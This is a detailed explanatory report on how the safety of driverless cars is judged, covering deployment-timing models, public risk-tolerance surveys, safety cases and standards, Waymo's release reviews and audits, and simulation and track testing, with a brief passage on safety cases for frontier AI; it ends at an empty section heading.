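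The model's result also depends on the 20-year delay. RAND reasoned that driving software improves through experience on the road, so restricting the cars slows their improvement. *The Enemy of Good* considered rapid improvement without wide deployment and judged it implausible. That judgement can be disputed, because developers also learn from simulation, test cars with safety drivers and small fleets, and they learn less from the millionth mile on a familiar street than from the first. Retraining can also make the software worse at things it already did well. If a developer could reach near-perfection in five years of restricted operation instead of 20, far fewer people would die as a result of waiting.

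Waymo has expanded its taxi service in steps and still does only a tiny share of all driving, which matches neither scenario. The company gains experience while exposing relatively few people to risk, but such a small fleet can't save many lives.

Early crashes might also turn the public against the technology. Kalra said that a backlash "could grind the industry to a halt", which might cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the vehicles should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. The evidence for such a backlash is mixed so far. Cruise suspended its service after one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian in October 2023, and shut down the next year, but Waymo kept growing. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company, while she worked on the study,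 and stated that he had no influence on it.

### How much safety people ask for

The likelihood of a backlash depends partly on how much risk people will tolerate. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China how acceptable they found a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Some respondents rated the risks for ordinary cars and the rest rated them for self-driving cars. For equal shares of the two groups to accept the risk, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as ordinary cars.

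In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent combined those Chinese answers with 549 from South Korea, where the ratio for deaths was 5.5. People demanded less for injuries, with ratios of 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. As a check, the researchers told 120 other Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. This group accepted the taxi's risk about as readily as a comparison group accepted the risk of a human-driven taxi, but the self-driving taxi still frightened people more.

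Buyers may demand even more safety. In three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (*How safe is safe enough?*, 2021) traced consumers' very high safety demands to two biases. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs well. The other is most drivers' belief that they are better than average. Participants who thought they were safer drivers demanded more safety from the car. Someone who believes they are 30% safer than the average driver would see a car that is only 10% safer as a step down.

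This is partly reasonable, because a sober, attentive driver is safer than an average that includes drunk drivers. The "careful and competent" standard is based on the same reasoning.

Recent American surveys that ask about trust, rather than how safe a driverless vehicle should be, have found mostly negative views. AAA, a US motoring organisation, found in January 2025 that 13% of drivers would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier but below the 15% of 2022. Kelley Blue Book reports a sample of 888 adults and a margin of error of 4.4%, so the one-year rise could be largely noise. Fifty-three percent said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. The share who were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle fell from 66% to 61%, according to F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

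U.S. drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026), a study for AAA's research foundation. Drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways, so a general dislike of automation can't explain the decline. Malfunction was their most common worry.

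Regulators can't simply turn such answers into a safety threshold. Half of the Korean respondents would accept at most about 10 deaths a year per million people from human-driven cars, but the actual figure was 85. Taken literally, their answers would rule out ordinary driving, which they evidently tolerate. Most had no experience of a self-driving car, and people are bad at judging very small probabilities. The Chinese and Korean samples were also not representative. The questions in those surveys didn't mention the deaths that might occur while a country waits for safer cars, so we can't tell from the answers how people would make the choice that RAND modelled. Liu, Wang and Vincent say their thresholds aren't meant for immediate regulatory use.

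### Risks that someone else chooses

A survey about riding in a robotaxi also leaves out the person crossing the street in front of it. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish between the people who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those who face it. A company that runs robotaxis in a suburb decides how they drive. The passengers face a risk, but they chose to get in, and the company is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers also face a risk, but they can keep the cars off their streets only by campaigning for a ban. Within the limits of traffic law, the company can decide as it likes.

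Douglas and colleagues, drawing on the philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm, call this relationship domination, meaning that one party has power over another that no effective, publicly known rules restrain. They distinguish wrongs from harms. For example, a reckless driver who hits nobody may still have wronged the people nearby. It seems to follow that a company could halve pedestrian deaths and still wrong pedestrians if it were free to raise their risk again with its next update.

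Human drivers also endanger pedestrians without their consent. But drivers hold licences, are personally responsible for what they do and can be hurt in their own crashes. A developer is not in the car, and Douglas and colleagues warn that people who benefit from a risk without bearing it may take too much of it. Drivers and developers differ only in degree here, since the driver of a heavy pickup is in little physical danger when hitting a pedestrian, and a company can lose its business after a single crash.

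The argument doesn't establish how many deaths are acceptable. It supports requiring the developer to reduce the risk and account for crashes, and setting rules that the company can't waive.

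## How a safety case is built and why it is disputed

Before a company removes the driver from its cars, it has to satisfy itself, and often a regulator, that the cars are safe enough. Crash statistics can't show this for cars that have not yet driven without a human driver. Developers therefore write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument applies only to that use, so a case for taxis on city streets doesn't cover the same taxis on a freeway.

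### From chemical plants to cars

In the 1980s, British rules began requiring operators of hazardous chemical plants to report on each site's dangers and how they controlled them. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the safety case to those reports. The method spread to offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every platform's operator submit a safety case to the regulator. Britain's Ministry of Defence also came to require safety cases from its suppliers.

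Older safety rules mostly specified what equipment operators had to install. With a safety case, the operator must instead explain why its equipment and procedures are enough for one particular platform. This is useful when nobody has a proven list of rules, as with self-driving cars. According to Wagner and Carlan, Uber's self-driving unit was the first to use a safety case for such cars. Aurora acquired the framework when it bought the unit in 2021.

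### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe as a driverless taxi in Phoenix". Nobody can test that directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until evidence such as a test result, a log or an analysis can support each one. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, for instance why 5,000 simulated junctions are enough to conclude that the car yields at real ones.

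Every argument also relies on assumptions. A developer may assume that road crews set out cones as the state's manual prescribes. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. If all the junctions were recorded on dry summer days, that is a defeater for a claim about driving in January.

Most of these arguments are inductive, so true evidence makes the conclusion more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises, if true, would justify enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. A sound argument can later become unsound, for example if the city builds a new kind of junction that makes a premise false.

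Engineers often draw the structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. Rectangles contain the claims, with the broadest at the top. Parallelograms explain how the engineers divided a claim, ovals mark assumptions, and circles at the bottom refer to the evidence. Tim Kelly of the University of York did much to establish the notation, and *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) credits him with developing the modern concept of a safety case in the late 1990s.

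### One branch: closed road-work lanes

Suppose a developer wants to show that "the vehicle does not enter closed road-work lanes", a claim that Waymo's freeway service had trouble meeting. The developer might divide this claim into four subclaims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the car recognises a closure in time to stay out of it | Detection rates on recorded closures that the network never saw in training, separated by light, weather and speed | The recordings show many cones but few barrels, or hardly any closures at night |
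| Maps: the car's map shows every closure the road authority has announced | Logs of how long each closure took to reach the cars | A crew closes a lane in an emergency, or moves the cones overnight |
| Planning: the car never chooses a path into a lane it has registered as closed | Simulated closures combined with other hazards, and a review of the rule in the code | The planner swerves into the closed lane to avoid a lorry |
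| Fallback: a car that can't interpret the scene stops clear of both the works and fast traffic | Tests in which engineers disable sensors near a closure and record where and when the car stops | Barriers block the shoulder, so the car can stop only in a live lane |

The developer also has to defend the division into four sub-claims. A remote helper might suggest a route through the roadworks, a police officer might wave the car into the closed lane, or a crew might close a lane while the car is already in it. None of the sub-claims covers these situations, so the developer has to either add claims or explicitly limit where the car drives.

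A fault tree can put numbers on the branch. It is a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and Wagner and Carlan use it to give each part of the system a share of the acceptable risk. Say that the developer will tolerate 10 wrongful entries for every 100,000 closures its cars meet. Perception misses 1 closure in 1,000, the map lacks 1 in 20, and the planner makes a mistake at 1 in 50,000. Leaving the fallback aside, a car enters a closed lane if perception and the map both fail or if the planner does:

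wrongful entries per closure = (1/1,000 × 1/20) + 1/50,000 = 0.00007

That is 7 per 100,000, which meets the target. But multiplying the first two numbers assumes that perception and the map fail independently. Emergency closures are likely both to have few cones and to be missing from the map. If the map lacks half of the closures that perception misses, the result is 52 per 100,000, more than five times the target. Perception and the map have the same overall failure rates in both calculations, so testing each separately would not reveal the difference.

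### What each standard requires

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, deals with faults, such as a camera that stops working. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine how rigorous the engineering work must be. The standard also requires a safety case.

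The rating for control doesn't fit a car without a driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026), by staff of the truck developer Torc Robotics and others, proposes also measuring how reliably the system can hand over to its own fallback and how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do. The paper grades the fallback twice on a four-step scale, once as designed and once as supported by tests in a given setting. If the car is designed to leave the road but barriers mean it can only stop in its lane, the grades differ. The developer then has to qualify its claim, do more tests or keep the car away from such places.

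Human drivers also do things that nobody thought to write into a standard. Koopman (2024) lists coping with surprises, staying within operating limits and interpreting traffic rules sensibly, and argues that safety needs new definitions once no human does these things.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault. For example, the camera and the software may both work as designed, yet the network doesn't recognise orange barrels in low sun. Engineers using this standard look for the conditions that trigger such failures, but they can't list every possible condition.

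UL 4600, first published in 2020, concerns the completeness of the safety case as a whole. It lists subjects that the case should address, but sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. A developer working through the list would have to address temporary signs or hand signals, for example, but could still do so poorly.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating an automated driving system as a whole, while ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers learned components. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) described the purpose of the then-draft ISO/PAS 8800 as industry-specific guidance on safety-related machine learning in road vehicles. In the road-works example, ISO/PAS 8800 would direct attention to whether the training data contain the kinds of closure the car will meet, and to what the developer does when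 closures in a new city look different.

These standards largely leave it to the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. Wagner and Carlan note that under ISO 21448, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept.

### How Waymo, Aurora and others organise the argument

Waymo has published the most about its approach. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), written by Waymo staff, takes the absence of unreasonable risk as its top claim. It covers hazards from the vehicle's hardware and computing, from its driving, and from the running of the service, including remote assistance. For each evaluation method, the safety case has to show that its criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the cars meet it.

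One such method compares the software with a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. The software has to do at least as well as the model across groups of simulated conflicts. The test covers only conflicts that another road user starts, so Waymo needs other methods for dangers that its own car creates, such as driving into a work zone.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo decides whether to release a new version. The company reviews it against twelve criteria:

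| What the reviewers examine | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Design and testing | Analysis of hazards; cybersecurity; verification of requirements |
| Predicted driving | Avoiding collisions; collision rate; obeying traffic rules; obstructing traffic; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations that could cause severe injury |
| Known problems | Worst plausible outcome of each software bug; risks still awaiting a fix |
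| Cars already in service | Monitoring, and the ability to suspend the service |

Analysts assess the collision rate by combining real and simulated collisions and near misses, then comparing the result with a human benchmark at each level of severity. The road-works claim would fall under several criteria, because entering a closed lane breaks a traffic rule and stopping in front of one could obstruct fast traffic.

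The specialist in charge of each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can approve a release but limit the total mileage, rule out driving in dense fog or allow fewer miles in a city where the company has less experience. Favarò and colleagues think the twelve results can't yet be combined into a complete numerical total, so the board makes a qualitative judgement. A single event can still block a release, and Favarò and colleagues report that this has happened.

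Aurora divides its argument into five claims: that its vehicle drives proficiently in normal conditions, is safe when something fails, withstands foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and improves continuously, and that the company is trustworthy.

The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, written by Wagner and Carlan at the consultancy Edge Case Research, is a template that any developer can adapt. It reduces the argument to three parts: "Live It Right", "Engineer It Right" and "Operate It Right". "Live It Right" concerns the organisation, including whether its managers would pull the cars off freeways if the evidence no longer supported driving there. In the road-works example, detection tests would belong to "Engineer It Right" and the logs of map updates to "Operate It Right".

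The template is meant for the period before a fleet has driven enough miles to produce meaningful crash statistics. Until then, Wagner and Carlan rely on sound engineering, testing, a good safety culture and feedback after launch. They also reject launching with low standards on the promise that later updates will fix the bugs.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. Favarò and colleagues cite her 2020 white paper for the concern that developers may assemble a case afterwards from favourable results. They also report the criticism that the tree notation worsens the bias by presenting claims as starkly independent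 of one another. The fault-tree calculation for road works went wrong for a similar reason.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

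Waymo responds by including doubts in the safety case itself. The case uses tables instead of a tree, with separate columns for limitations and counter-arguments beside each argument and its evidence. Safety specialists who did not develop the evaluation methods write the case. The owners of those methods check it for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. This arrangement is better than leaving the job to the engineers whose work is under review, but everyone involved works inside the company that wants to launch the cars.

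Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, recommend writing the safety argument alongside the system from the earliest stage. In their experience, the car industry often leaves it until just before release. A team that collects its evidence first tends to build the argument around that evidence. For example, a team with a million pictures of traffic cones may write a claim about cones when it needs one about road closures.

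Writing the argument early would help with that, because the company would notice which kinds of evidence were missing while it still had time to gather them, but it would still want to launch. Leveson's objection is therefore a good reason to have outsiders challenge the argument, though it doesn't show that a company would find more hazards if it wrote no argument at all. Favarò and colleagues themselves accept that the quality of an argument doesn't establish the quality of the driving system.

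### Which cases the public can read

No developer of a driverless service appears to have published a complete safety case with its evidence, so readers can see what questions the developers ask but can't check their answers. Waymo's 2023 paper explains the method but expressly leaves out the case itself. The 2025 paper omits the numerical targets, and one criterion gives its threshold as "X%". Aurora has published the top four levels of its argument. The Open Autonomy framework goes down nine levels, but it is a template with no results for any particular vehicle.

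Even specialists may not know whether a company has a public, externally verified safety case. When someone on a system-safety mailing list asked whether Waymo had one, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin replied that he didn't know (Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*). He expected separate cases for London and for Waymo's American operations.

Waymo can fairly reply that it discloses a lot by the industry's standards. Waymo (2025) claimed that no other autonomous vehicle company had shared as much detail about its safety processes. On the missing targets, Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. That explains why there is no common threshold, but Waymo could still publish its own. The need to protect details of security weaknesses is a better reason for secrecy, but a company could withhold those details and release the rest.

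Wagner and Carlan say that safety should not be a competitive advantage and that regulators often receive "incomplete and optimistic views of risk". However, they don't intend to publish the templates for the detailed documents on which their own framework depends.

### Who checks the argument

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited how Waymo manages its safety case. Over several months, its auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff. They also spent several days observing Waymo's remote assistance operation for a separate audit. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors confirmed that the safety case programme follows guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and meets ISO 15026-2, an international standard for safety cases.

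This audit covered Waymo's processes, so it could show that the company has a good procedure for testing a claim about road works, but not that the cars stay out of closed lanes. Seven months after announcing the result, Waymo recalled cars because they might drive into closed lanes. The recall doesn't contradict the audit result, so an audit of a process can't replace a check of the claims themselves.

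Other reviews have examined the arguments more directly. Edge Case Research reviewed Uber's framework before Uber published it. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a method for judging both the argument and the quality of its evidence, and reports applying it to cases from several developers. The method compares their arguments with existing ones such as the Open Autonomy framework, which Wagner co-wrote. An assessor who compares cases with a framework they helped write may overlook whatever it omits.

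When the developer picks the assessor, the assessor also has a commercial reason not to be too harsh. Developers have some justification for this arrangement, because the evidence is confidential, few people have the expertise to judge it, and a certification company that approves a dangerous vehicle damages its own reputation. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) includes whether the applicant has passed a safety case audit by "competent and qualified independent auditors". A regulator that wanted more assurance could choose the auditors itself and have the developer pay them. Countries differ in how far the law requires a safety case.

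### Keeping the argument up to date

Driving software changes often, so a safety case written for last year's release may not describe the current one. Wagner and Carlan warn that an outdated case gives a false sense of safety. They want developers to review and republish the case after every safety-relevant change, using software that traces which claims each change affects. If engineers retrain the perception network, for example, they would have to recheck the claim about detecting road works and any fallback tests that used the old network.

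Waymo's safety case instead mainly defends the methods the company uses to judge each release, and each new version has to pass the twelve criteria. Because the methods change more slowly than the software, the argument stays current for longer, but it gives less information about the particular version on the road.

Developers can also check their claims while the cars are driving. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. UL 4600 introduced the idea for autonomous vehicles. Lagging indicators count harm and near misses, such as crashes or wrongful entries into closed lanes. Leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as cones that perception detected late. A fleet produces data on leading indicators much faster, but they are useful only if they predict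 crashes, which the developer has to verify as the miles accumulate.

Wagner and Carlan call a case linked to such measurements "live", and say that a violation should prompt action, up to grounding the fleet. They admit that developers will need time to build live cases. It is also hard to decide in advance how much service to give up when an indicator is violated. Too strict a threshold for late cone detections will leave the cars idle over trivial errors, while with too loose a threshold the warning may come after a worker has been hit.

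Loba and colleagues propose a life cycle for the safety argument in which engineers set a baseline, develop the argument together with the vehicle, and maintain it for as long as the vehicle is in use. Their example is a car that reaches the edge of its operational design domain.

### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, written with two colleagues, go further and calculate how confidence in a claim should change during operation. They use a simulated system that detects traffic cones at highway construction sites. In its initial test, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Their method divides the evidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

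belief = 2,334 / (2,334 + 106 + 2) = 0.9558

disbelief = 106 / (2,334 + 106 + 2) = 0.0434

uncertainty = 2 / (2,334 + 106 + 2) = 0.0008

The constant 2 represents the lack of knowledge before the test, and its effect shrinks as observations accumulate. Once the system is running, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones the network misses in each image and counts the image as a violation if that share is above the threshold. Belief in the claim grows gradually during periods without violations, but a violation immediately shifts some of that belief to disbelief.

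The penalty is a deliberate departure from ordinary statistical updating. With simple counting, the network's estimated success rate is 95.6% after the first test, and ten failures in a row would then lower it only to 95.2%, because the old successes outweigh them. Yet such a run could mean that a city has started using a kind of cone the network doesn't recognise. A rule that reacts at once is more useful in that situation, although its output is better suited to raising an alarm than to estimating how often the claim is true.

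Four decimal places can make such numbers look more trustworthy than they are. An uncertainty of 0.0008 reflects only the sample size, not whether the test images resemble real construction sites, so Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty by hand, and someone has to judge how much. The cone score is also only indirect evidence for the claim that matters. A car might need to see only three cones out of thirty to recognise a closure, or it might see all thirty and misjudge which side is closed.

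One reason to use numbers is that the usual qualitative treatment is crude. A defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged, so the argument can't show that a claim has become somewhat weaker. A team that uses numbers must also state how sure it is, and others can then disagree with a particular figure. Numbers are most credible near the bottom of the tree, where people can count things. A single confidence score for "this vehicle is acceptably safe" would combine hundreds of judgements about how the claims depend on one another, and the road-works example shows that one such judgement, if wrong, can change a result more than sevenfold.

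### What frontier AI has borrowed

Developers and researchers have adopted the safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes work that uses the same division into claims, arguments and evidence, along with reusable templates and links to current test results. One addition is the inability argument, that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. A car developer can't argue this way, because any car moving at speed can kill. The argument also stops applying once a later model acquires the skill.

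Safety cases transfer imperfectly to general-purpose AI models, because these models aren't limited to a defined domain as a driverless taxi is, and developers discover some of their abilities only after training. Lee and colleagues add that evaluators often have no correct answer to measure a model against, so they compare it with an existing system that nobody has certified. An organisation that builds on another company's model may not control updates to that model, so its safety case can go out of date without the organisation knowing.

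## What simulation and track tests can show

Much of the evidence in a driverless car's safety case comes from simulators and test tracks, because severe crashes are too rare on the road to provide enough data quickly. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, cite estimates that a developer would need more than 10 billion miles of American driving to show a statistically significant effect on fatal crashes. Waymo's fleet would need 50 years to drive 10 billion miles at about 200 million miles a year, and its software would change many times in that period.

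In scenario-based testing, developers run the car through representative and dangerous traffic situations and see what it does, instead of accumulating miles. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes this approach.

### From a crash report to a test

Developers get scenarios from crash records, from driving logs that contain near misses, and from hazard analysis. Hazard analysis starts from a weakness of the system, such as a camera that sees poorly when facing low sun, and looks for situations where it would matter. They then define a class of scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and vary the speeds, distances and light.

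*Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) points out that a scenario class usually contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, so developers can run only a sample. The paper proposes ways to measure how much the scenarios in a sample differ, because running a thousand nearly identical ones adds little.

Scoring a run usually means checking whether the car crashed, how hard it hit, and how a human driver would have done. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 miles per hour (11 metres per second) when a pedestrian appears, and it can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The software needs 0.5 seconds to start braking, and a modelled human needs 1 second.

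| Distance at which she appears | Software | Modelled human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 16 metres | Stops in time | Hits her at 16 mph |
| 12 metres | Hits her at 12 mph | Hits her at 23 mph |
| 5 metres | Hits her at 25 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |

The overall score depends heavily on how many runs the developer does at each distance. With 900 runs at 25 metres and 100 at 12 metres, the software and the human both avoid 90% of collisions. With the proportions reversed, both avoid 10%.

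### Waymo's software in old fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, started with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. For 91 of these, the records were usable and the road had not changed. They replaced only the drivers of cars and other light vehicles without trailers, on mapped roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour. These limits left 72 crashes and 91 drivers.

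An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that Waymo would use the results. Waymo then replaced one driver at a time with its software in simulation. Each simulation started before the other road user came within sensor range and was timed so that the two would collide unless the software reacted, because the other road user could not. Waymo ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

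In 52 cases the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided every collision. In the other 39 it replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's move. It avoided 32 of those collisions, made no difference in 3 where another vehicle hit the car from behind, and reduced the severity of 4. In one of those 4, braking cut the impact speed from 39 to 13 miles per hour and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%.

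The perfect score in the first group is not very impressive. Many of those drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned across oncoming traffic, and software that stops at red lights won't make the first of these mistakes. A collection of human crashes also contains no mistakes that only software makes, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated system may fail in different ways from a person.

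The second group is better evidence of how the software handles danger. In 20 of the 32 collisions it avoided, the software didn't need to brake or steer hard, and it is unclear why the human drivers in the same position were in fatal crashes. They may have been distracted, or the reconstructions may have wrongly given the software more time than the humans had. Scanlon and colleagues accept that either is possible. Their simulations also mostly left out the surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the drivers' view.

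The study used Waymo's software from February 2021 and crashes on dry roads, so it provides little evidence about the freeway service that Waymo started later.

### Comparing the software with an attentive human

Police recorded many of the drivers in the fatal Chandler crashes as impaired, so doing better than them is a low bar. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared the software with a model of a sober, attentive driver that Waymo uses in its safety case. The model drives more consistently than any real person. It reacts once enough evidence of danger has built up, then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, with or without a swerve.

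The comparison covered the 16 Chandler cases in which Waymo's software had to take emergency action. The software prevented 12 collisions and removed 93% of the estimated serious-injury risk, while the model prevented 10 and removed 84%. In all six cases where the model crashed, the software did better, mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of the six, the model had not begun to brake or steer before the impact.

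This is decent evidence of fast reactions, but the sample is very small. The difference in collisions prevented comes from two cases, both with a vehicle turning left across the car's path.

The model also takes over only after the conflict has begun, at the speed and position set by Waymo's software, so it can't show whether a careful person would have slowed down earlier. In one of the crashes, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit. The model started at Waymo's speed, which was exactly the limit, and its injury risk was slightly higher than the original driver's.

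Because of this inheritance, a change to the software can change the benchmark too. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a release that slowed down where the previous one had passed. The number of simulated collisions rose, but the new behaviour also affected when the human model started its evasive manoeuvres. A developer that compared the software only with the model could miss such a rise.

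### Training traffic to be dangerous

Replaying fatal crashes tests only situations that have already occurred. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan instead trained simulated drivers to make risky manoeuvres that a car rarely meets on the road. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how the researchers drove a real car on an urban and a highway test track while a computer surrounded it with virtual vehicles controlled by these drivers.

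The university reports that this reduced the miles needed for testing by 99.99%, or a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of 1,000 for time and cost. With either reduction, a developer could finish testing that would otherwise take decades of driving.

The virtual drivers were hard to train because ordinary traffic is so uneventful. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain the problem statistically. A neural network learns from an average over many recorded moments. If only one moment in a million is dangerous, the other 999,999 contribute nothing useful to the average, but they do add noise. Liu and Feng show that removing them leaves the expected average unchanged, and that

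variance with all moments ≥ variance with dangerous moments only ÷ share of moments that are dangerous

If one moment in a million is dangerous, the variance falls at least a millionfold. This result assumes that individual signals are about equally large in safe and dangerous moments. Someone also has to decide which moments count as dangerous, and these must include near misses as well as crashes because the network has to learn from both.

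### Recovering the real-world rate

A test full of reckless drivers produces far more collisions than real traffic, so its raw crash rate is meaningless. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

weight = probability of the situation in real traffic ÷ its probability in the test

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 1 in every 10,000 times a car passes a parked van, and the car hits her in 2% of those cases. That is 2 collisions per million passes. A plain simulation of 10,000 passes would include about one such pedestrian and probably no collision.

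If the tester makes her step out in half of the 10,000 runs, there will be about 5,000 encounters and 100 collisions. Each of these runs has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

100 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000002

which is again 2 per million. A plain simulation would need 50 million passes to produce 100 collisions.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses this method with simulated traffic that learns to cause accidents. It also ranks dangerous scenarios by how likely they are in normal traffic, so engineers can start with the most likely failures.

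The estimate is only as accurate as the real-world probability used to calculate it. If pedestrians actually step out on 1 in 2,000 passes, the same 100 collisions imply a rate of 10 per million. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) therefore calls for reliable data on ordinary driving and on more frequent risky events.

Weighting also becomes unstable in complicated scenes. Suppose 20 other drivers each behave badly 10% of the time in reality and 50% of the time in the test. The weight of a run is then the product of 20 factors, one for each driver, which are 0.2 for bad behaviour and 1.8 for good behaviour. This weight ranges from about 0.00000000000001 to more than 100,000, so a handful of runs may dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng note that this had limited most such tests to short scenes with few moving objects. Changing the other drivers' behaviour only at dangerous moments helps, because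 the product then has far fewer factors.

### Simulated people and simulated sensors

Weights can correct for how often something happens in a test, but not for simulated drivers behaving unlike real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compared generated crashes with real ones. In the real crashes, drivers braked increasingly hard as the collision approached. In crashes from two existing generators, LD-scene and Strive, the other driver mostly kept accelerating towards the car under test. A car that can't avoid such a driver doesn't necessarily have a fault worth fixing. The paper's own generator, CrashSim, reproduces the braking more closely.

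Models of people also affect the crash counts that developers publish. When a safety driver takes over, Waymo can simulate what its software would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that the company checks whether the simulated car overlaps the recorded positions of other road users. If the simulated car brakes, the recorded car behind may drive through it, so Waymo may also have to simulate how that driver would have reacted. Of the 47 contacts Waymo reported from 6.1 million miles in 2019, 29 happened only in simulation.

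Simulated sensors have a similar weakness. The Chandler study modelled the sensors' range, field of view and delays, but only their average performance. Accidents may be more likely when a sensor performs unusually badly, for example when the sun shines directly into a camera.

Some newer simulators use neural networks to generate camera images or lidar points, so a developer can add snow to a street that its cars have recorded only in summer. However, the generator learns from recordings, as the driving software does. If these contain hardly any people in wheelchairs, the driving software may fail to recognise one, and the generator may not produce one realistic enough to expose the failure.

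### Checking the simulator against a real car

A track test uses real tyres, brakes and sensors, but it is slow. A crew that stages an encounter every ten minutes gets through 48 in an eight-hour day. Even if the car passes all 48, the crew can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 6% of the time. That limit is far too weak to show that the car is safe in rare emergencies.

Track tests are more useful for checking a simulator. Engineers can stage the pedestrian encounter with a dummy, reproduce the same run in simulation, and compare when the car brakes and where it stops. If the car stops 2 metres short of the dummy on the track but 3 metres short in simulation, the simulator overstates the safety margin. Agreement supports the simulator only under similar conditions, so a test on a dry track can't validate simulated braking on a wet road.

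The Michigan method, which puts a real car in virtual traffic, falls between simulation and track testing. It tests the car's actual braking and steering, but not whether its cameras would detect the other vehicles, because those vehicles are not physically there.

Road data can reveal errors that simulation and track tests miss. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that the company considers neither simulation nor actual driving sufficient by itself.

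### Scenarios missing from the list

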